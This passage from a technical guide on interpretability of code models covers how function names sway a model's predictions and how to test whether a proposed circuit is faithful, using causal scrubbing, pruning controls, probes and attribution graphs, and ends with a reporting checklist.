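| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, original code | 22.2 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, neutral names | 20.7 | 16.0 |
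| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, half of each | 21.3 | 13.2 |

Training on neutral names made the models less vulnerable to misleading ones, but slightly worse on ordinary code. Mixing the two kinds of training data prevented most of the decline on ordinary code, but also removed most of the protection against misleading names. The third model, CodeBERT, showed the same trade-off.

Shen and colleagues see the remaining gap as a sign that the problem is entrenched, but their scoring method makes this hard to judge. Haldar and Hockenmaier showed that human descriptions often reuse words from function names. A model could therefore describe the body correctly and still lose points because those words were missing from its input. Shen and colleagues point out that only 2 of their 600 descriptions contain the exact function name, but a description can share the words "count" and "words" with `count_words`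 without containing the full name. Testing the same methods on output prediction would avoid this problem, because the correct answer doesn't depend on the names.

### Do models neglect function bodies?

Output prediction gives the strongest evidence that models neglect the function body. When the whole body is in the prompt and the task is to predict what the code returns, the function's name has no bearing on the correct answer. If the body returns `True` for `is_odd(4)`, a model that answers `False` is wrong, even though names are usually useful. The `randomNum` result is especially strong evidence because Gemma gave the right range once the names were neutral.

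Models usually do well with neutral names, so they must get a lot of information from the code itself. The addition feature in Claude also depends on function bodies. "Neglect" is therefore too strong as a general description. Models probably use both sources but give the name too much weight when the body contradicts it, especially when the name offers a quick answer and the body requires several steps of calculation.

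Trusting names also makes sense in much of code models' work. During completion, part of the body may not exist yet, and the name is often the best clue to what the programmer intends. The body of a function from another file may not be in the prompt. If a function named `is_even` returns `True` for odd numbers, the most likely explanation is a bug in the body. A test that expects `is_even(4)` to be `True` would catch that bug, although Abdelsalam and colleagues count such a test as an error. They acknowledge that neither the name nor the code is automatically right when the two conflict.

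Training models to ignore names altogether is therefore a mistake, as the lower scores on ordinary code already suggest. A better goal would be for a name's influence to depend on the rest of the prompt. Researchers could measure this with the logit difference between `True` and `False` after a call to `is_even(4)`, first with the body missing and then with a body that tests for odd numbers. Repeating both measurements with the name `is_odd` would show how much the name matters in each case. If the name's effect is just as large when the body is visible, the model is giving the body too little weight. If the effect shrinks to almost nothing, the model relies on the name mainly when it has no better evidence.

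## Checking that a proposed mechanism is the one the model uses

Suppose that patching the `count_words` file has produced a tidy explanation. The line break after the function body stores "returns a number", an attention head copies this to the closing bracket of the call, and ` >` takes the lead there. This proposed circuit could still be wrong or badly incomplete. The head might carry only a small part of the effect, or it might behave this way only when other parts of the model are switched off. Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit matches what the whole model does, and researchers can check it with five questions:

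| Question | Test on the example |
|---|---|
| Is the circuit sufficient? | Replace the output of everything else and see whether ` >` keeps its lead |
| Is it necessary? | Replace only the circuit's output and see whether the lead disappears |
| Does it predict failures? | Write new files on which the model should go wrong if the explanation is right |
| Is it stable? | Search again with other methods and random seeds |
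| Do controls do nothing? | Repeat each intervention on random components of the same kind and number |

### Sufficiency and necessity

The result of a sufficiency test depends on what replaces the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows this with the GPT-2 circuit for the prompts about John and Mary. The circuit's discoverers described it as a set of connections but tested it by replacing whole components with averages. The paper also tests individual connections and finds that the circuit's score is highly sensitive to such choices. A claim that a circuit is "90% faithful" therefore means little without a description of the ablation method.

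Gao and colleagues often found that their pruned models gave badly calibrated probabilities, so after the search they rescaled and shifted the final logits. They say it is unclear whether this correction is justified in general.

A circuit that contained half the model would probably pass both tests, so it also matters whether every part is necessary. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies formal tests to six published circuits, including one for unnecessary parts. The docstring circuit passed that test. In two of the circuits, however, removing 20% of the connections hardly changed how well they approximated the model.

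A circuit can also lack a step the model needs, because activation patching misses whatever is the same in both prompts. For example, when the model predicts either `.add` or `+=`, patching misses the components that copy the variable's name to the end of the prompt.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a method that this AI safety group published in 2022, is a stricter test. Researchers must say what information each part of the circuit carries, as well as which parts belong to it. The test then makes every replacement that this explanation allows:

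1. Replace the state of each part of the circuit with its state on another prompt that agrees on the relevant information.
2. Replace everything outside the circuit with states from random prompts.
3. Do all this in a single run, working back from the output to the input, and measure how much of the model's performance survives.

If the model's state at the line break in the example encodes only "returns a number", replacing it with the state at a line break in a file about prices or dates should work just as well.

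Scrubbing uses states from real prompts rather than averages because an average can be a value that never occurs. For example, a component that outputs +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half has an average output of 0. Replacing its output with 0 also removes variation that normally disturbs the rest of the model, which can make a circuit look better than it is.

Redwood Research tested an explanation of how a small transformer judges whether parentheses are balanced. The model kept between 72% and 88% of its performance, depending on which claims the test included, and the most detailed version scored lowest. In a test of the standard account of induction heads, a two-layer model kept only 35%. This rose to 86% after several changes to the account, such as letting the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one.

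An explanation can pass the test and still be wrong. Scrubbing can't separate two properties that always occur together in the test prompts. If every function that returned a number also had "count" in its name, the explanation that a circuit detects the return type would pass even if the circuit only detected the word. An explanation can also score too high if it leaves out components that work against the answer.

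Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their sparse circuits don't meet this standard. In early experiments, the circuits held up much worse when the irrelevant parts were replaced with random states than when they were replaced with averages. They defend using averages by arguing that pushing a model into unusual states should lower a circuit's score far more often than raise it.

Buck Shlegeris, who helped create causal scrubbing, later concluded that nobody has ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size, and that the low scores helped persuade the group to give up this kind of research.

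### A search that can find circuits for nonsense

In February 2026, a researcher replicated the pruning experiments with weight-sparse models trained on simple English stories. The main result mostly held. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model with the same task loss, and the circuits looked interpretable. The researcher then checked whether the circuits matched the full models and found that they differed in several ways.

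One task was to continue sentences such as "when Leo went home," with "he" or "she". In a nonsense version, the correct answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A model trained on stories is unlikely to have learned this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that performed the nonsense task with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. With so many nodes to switch on or off, pruning can find a combination whose effects happen to add up to an arbitrary target answer.

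The difference between 10 and 30 nodes is somewhat reassuring. As a control, anyone who reports a pruned circuit could also report how large a circuit the same search needs for a nonsense version of the task.

Pruning also changed what some nodes did. One node responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned one. In the pronoun circuit, a head that attended strongly to the name in the full model spread its attention evenly after pruning. An explanation of the full model based on the pruned model's activations would have been wrong about both components.

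The third problem was that many pruned circuits failed on new prompts. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him". The pruning data always paired a male name with a female one, so two rules gave the right answer: match the first name's gender, or choose the opposite of the second name's. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. On such prompts, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, so the rule they had kept can't explain the full model's success.

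The step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits may be part of the cause. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, so this step amplifies what is left, and a few weak contributions can then determine the answer. When the researcher fixed the scaling at its values in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing the scaling improved performance on same-gender prompts in a larger model but worsened it in a smaller one, so rescaling isn't the whole explanation.

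#### How much this says about the Python circuits

The replication used English stories and zero ablation, while Gao and colleagues used Python and mean ablation. The researcher chose zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but later thought mean ablation might have given more faithful ones. The results show that the pruning search can mislead, but not that the circuits for quotes and brackets are wrong or that training sparse models is a bad idea.

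The bracket circuit also correctly predicted mistakes on new prompts, including the unpruned model's errors on long lists, which is evidence that the story circuits lack. A circuit that existed only because of pruning would be unlikely to predict the unpruned model's errors on prompts not used in the search. On the same-gender prompts, by contrast, the bad circuits predicted errors that the unpruned model did not make.

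This support doesn't extend to all the original circuits. Gao and colleagues interpreted circuits by hand for only three of their 20 tasks, and they predicted failures in this way only for the bracket circuit.

### Testing single weights on ordinary text

Pruning starts with a task, so it can miss what a component does in the rest of the model's work. To avoid this, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* removes one weight at a time, finds the places in ordinary text where the predictions change most, and has a language model write a short Python rule for when the weight matters. To score a rule, it removes the weight everywhere and restores it only where the rule applies:

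```
recovery = 1 − [ loss(restored) − loss(full) ] / [ loss(removed) − loss(full) ]
score    = the smaller of: recovery where the rule applies,
                           1 − recovery where it does not
```

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10. Restoring the weight only where the proposed rule applies lowers the loss to 2.01, which recovers 0.9 of the increase. Restoring it only at the other positions lowers the loss to 2.08, which recovers 0.2 of the increase. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, so it is 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75. A rule that applies to more than half of all positions doesn't count. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' Python model, the rule "the current token is `import` or `from`" accounted for nearly all of the effect of removing it.

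The study tested this Python model, the sparse and dense story models from the February replication, and Pythia-70M. These are the shares of sampled nonzero weights with a rule that worked on new text:

| Model | One new sample | Reliably, over ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

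The conference abstract of the same work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives the less strict figures of 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones. The stricter column is the better guide, especially for Pythia-70M, where about half of the variation in scores came from the choice of text. In the sparse models, 85% to 90% of the variation reflected real differences between weights. Rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points with the language model that wrote the rules, but the four models' ranking did not change.

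These results make it more plausible that sparse models have parts with stable roles outside the pruning tasks. But a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes, so a rule can't confirm a circuit by itself. Rules can still help correct a description that is too coarse. For example, one neuron in the Python model seemed to detect numbers in general, but its nine input weights had separate rules, including ones for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

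### Bracket depth that a model encodes but may not need

A proposed circuit may include a step only because a probe could read the relevant information there. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested whether models use the information that probes can read, on a task where the correct computation is known exactly. They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on nested brackets of 20 or more types. After `([{}`, the next closing bracket must be `]`, because `[` is the most recent bracket still open. The depth, or number of open brackets, is 2 at that point, but a model doesn't need to know the depth if it can find the `[`.

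Probes could read bracket depth and the distance between brackets from the residual stream. On harder versions of the task, the depth probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, yet removing the directions it used didn't lower accuracy. Removing a few directions for distance also had almost no effect, while removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy substantially. Since removing that many directions can lower accuracy, the lack of an effect is more informative.

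When Sharma and colleagues blocked attention to the most recent open bracket, accuracy on brackets at least ten positions apart fell by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random position. Patching the state just after the second layer's attention step recovered everything, while patching it just before recovered nothing.

These models may still use depth. In further tests, Sharma and colleagues found that the depth and distance directions help compute where the second layer's head attends. The prediction doesn't need them at the point in the residual stream where the researchers removed them, but they may help the head find the right bracket. The models are also tiny, and their task depends on finding a single token, which may favour attention over other mechanisms.

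### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even if a circuit passes the tests for sufficiency and necessity, another search may find a different one that also passes. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked in GPT-2 for a circuit that handles the John and Mary prompts, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. Circuit A had 1,158 connections and circuit B had 1,289, and both chose the right name every time. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, about twice as many as two random sets of those sizes would share.

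The same happened with predicting parameter names in Python docstrings. Two circuits with accuracies of 98.9% and 100% shared 11% of their combined connections. In 20 searches, the circuits averaged about 1,000 connections and 99% accuracy, but only 18 connections appeared in every circuit. Without the penalty, 39 connections did.

Other search methods were unstable too. One found different circuits when it went through the attention heads in a different order, and another did so when the prompts contained different names. Chen and colleagues conclude that circuits are meaningful but that a search finds only one of many valid mechanisms.

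Their results allow a less radical reading, in which some of these alternative circuits work only because pruning has removed whatever would interfere with them. They tested circuits A and B with all other connections set to zero, as in the replication where pruning solved a nonsense task. Circuit B could do the task under those conditions. But when they removed circuit A from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, roughly what guessing between two names would give, even though 93% of circuit B's connections were still in place.

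What the search has to preserve also affects how consistent its results are. With one method, docstring circuits from different seeds overlapped by at least 34% when the search had to preserve the model's whole probability distribution, but by as little as 11% when it only had to preserve the right answer. The more consistent circuits were about twice as large, which raises the overlap somewhat, but the stricter requirement still seems to rule out many alternatives.

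Chen and colleagues also found a circuit of three connections that chose the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. A researcher who removed components only one at a time would have concluded that none of the three mattered. The connections form a chain, so it is odd that accuracy barely falls when only one is removed, and the study doesn't explain this in detail.

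### What attribution graphs get wrong

Attribution graphs avoid some of these problems because nobody prunes them to perform a task, but their predictions need checking too. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, examined graphs that predict how changing one feature affects the features in the next layer. Many sparse autoencoders give every feature a score, keep a fixed number with the highest scores and set the rest to zero. The standard graph assumes that the same features stay selected after the change. Here is a case with invented numbers in which the autoencoder keeps two features:

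| Feature | Score before | Score after | Actual value after | Graph's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| C | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 |

B's score falls by only 0.2, but that is enough for C to replace it. The graph misses the switch.

Such switches are common. In five public pairs of autoencoders for small Pythia models, setting one feature to zero changed the next layer's selection in 74% to 89% of cases. On one pair for Pythia-70M, the standard graph had a median error of 0.739, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change. Li's "margin graph", which adds the predicted changes to all the scores and then selects again, had a median error of 0.121.

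In Li's test, the margin graph was nevertheless worse at predicting changes in the model's preference for a verb that agrees with its subject. Its average error in the logit difference was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. When C replaces B, the autoencoder's description of the model's state changes a lot even if the state itself hardly changes. The autoencoder's reconstruction error normally changes in the opposite direction and cancels most of the difference, but Li's test held that error fixed.

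Selecting features also makes graphs harder to compare. Li trained autoencoders from different random seeds and translated the graph of one into the features of another. The translation preserved 85% of the graph when it could use all of the second autoencoder's features, but 47% when limited to the selected ones. Two graphs can therefore seem to show different mechanisms because a few features fall just below the cutoff in one of them.

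The problem depends on how an autoencoder selects features. For an autoencoder that keeps every positive score, the standard graph's error was only 0.075. Li also didn't test the transcoders that He and colleagues used to look for errors in generated code. A researcher can find the exact effect of a particular change by making it and running the model again. For 48 changes on a graphics processor, this was 3.5 times as fast as building the margin graph.

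### What to state before saying that a model uses a span

"The model uses the function body" is a claim about cause and effect, and paired prompts can support it without any circuit. "The model uses the function body through this head" needs much more. A report on a code model should state:

- **The claim and its scope.** Name the model, the span, the target token and the kind of code tested. If the only evidence is a probe, say that the information is decodable.
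- **The effect and its controls.** Give the change in the logit difference next to the change from a control edit or from random components. If an intervention has no effect, show that one of the same strength can have an effect elsewhere.
- **The replacement.** Say whether removed states became zero, an average or a state from another prompt, and whether the final logits needed rescaling.
- **Sufficiency and necessity separately.** Remove parts together as well as one at a time. Report the unexplained share too, as with the three quarters of the gap for `break` that the selected heads in Gemma-2 2B did not recover.
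- **New prompts.** Test the circuit on code that played no part in finding it, including files on which it should fail, and compare its mistakes with those of the full model.
- **Other searches.** Give the number of seeds and methods, and how much the resulting circuits overlap. If they differ, call the result "a circuit" rather than "the circuit".
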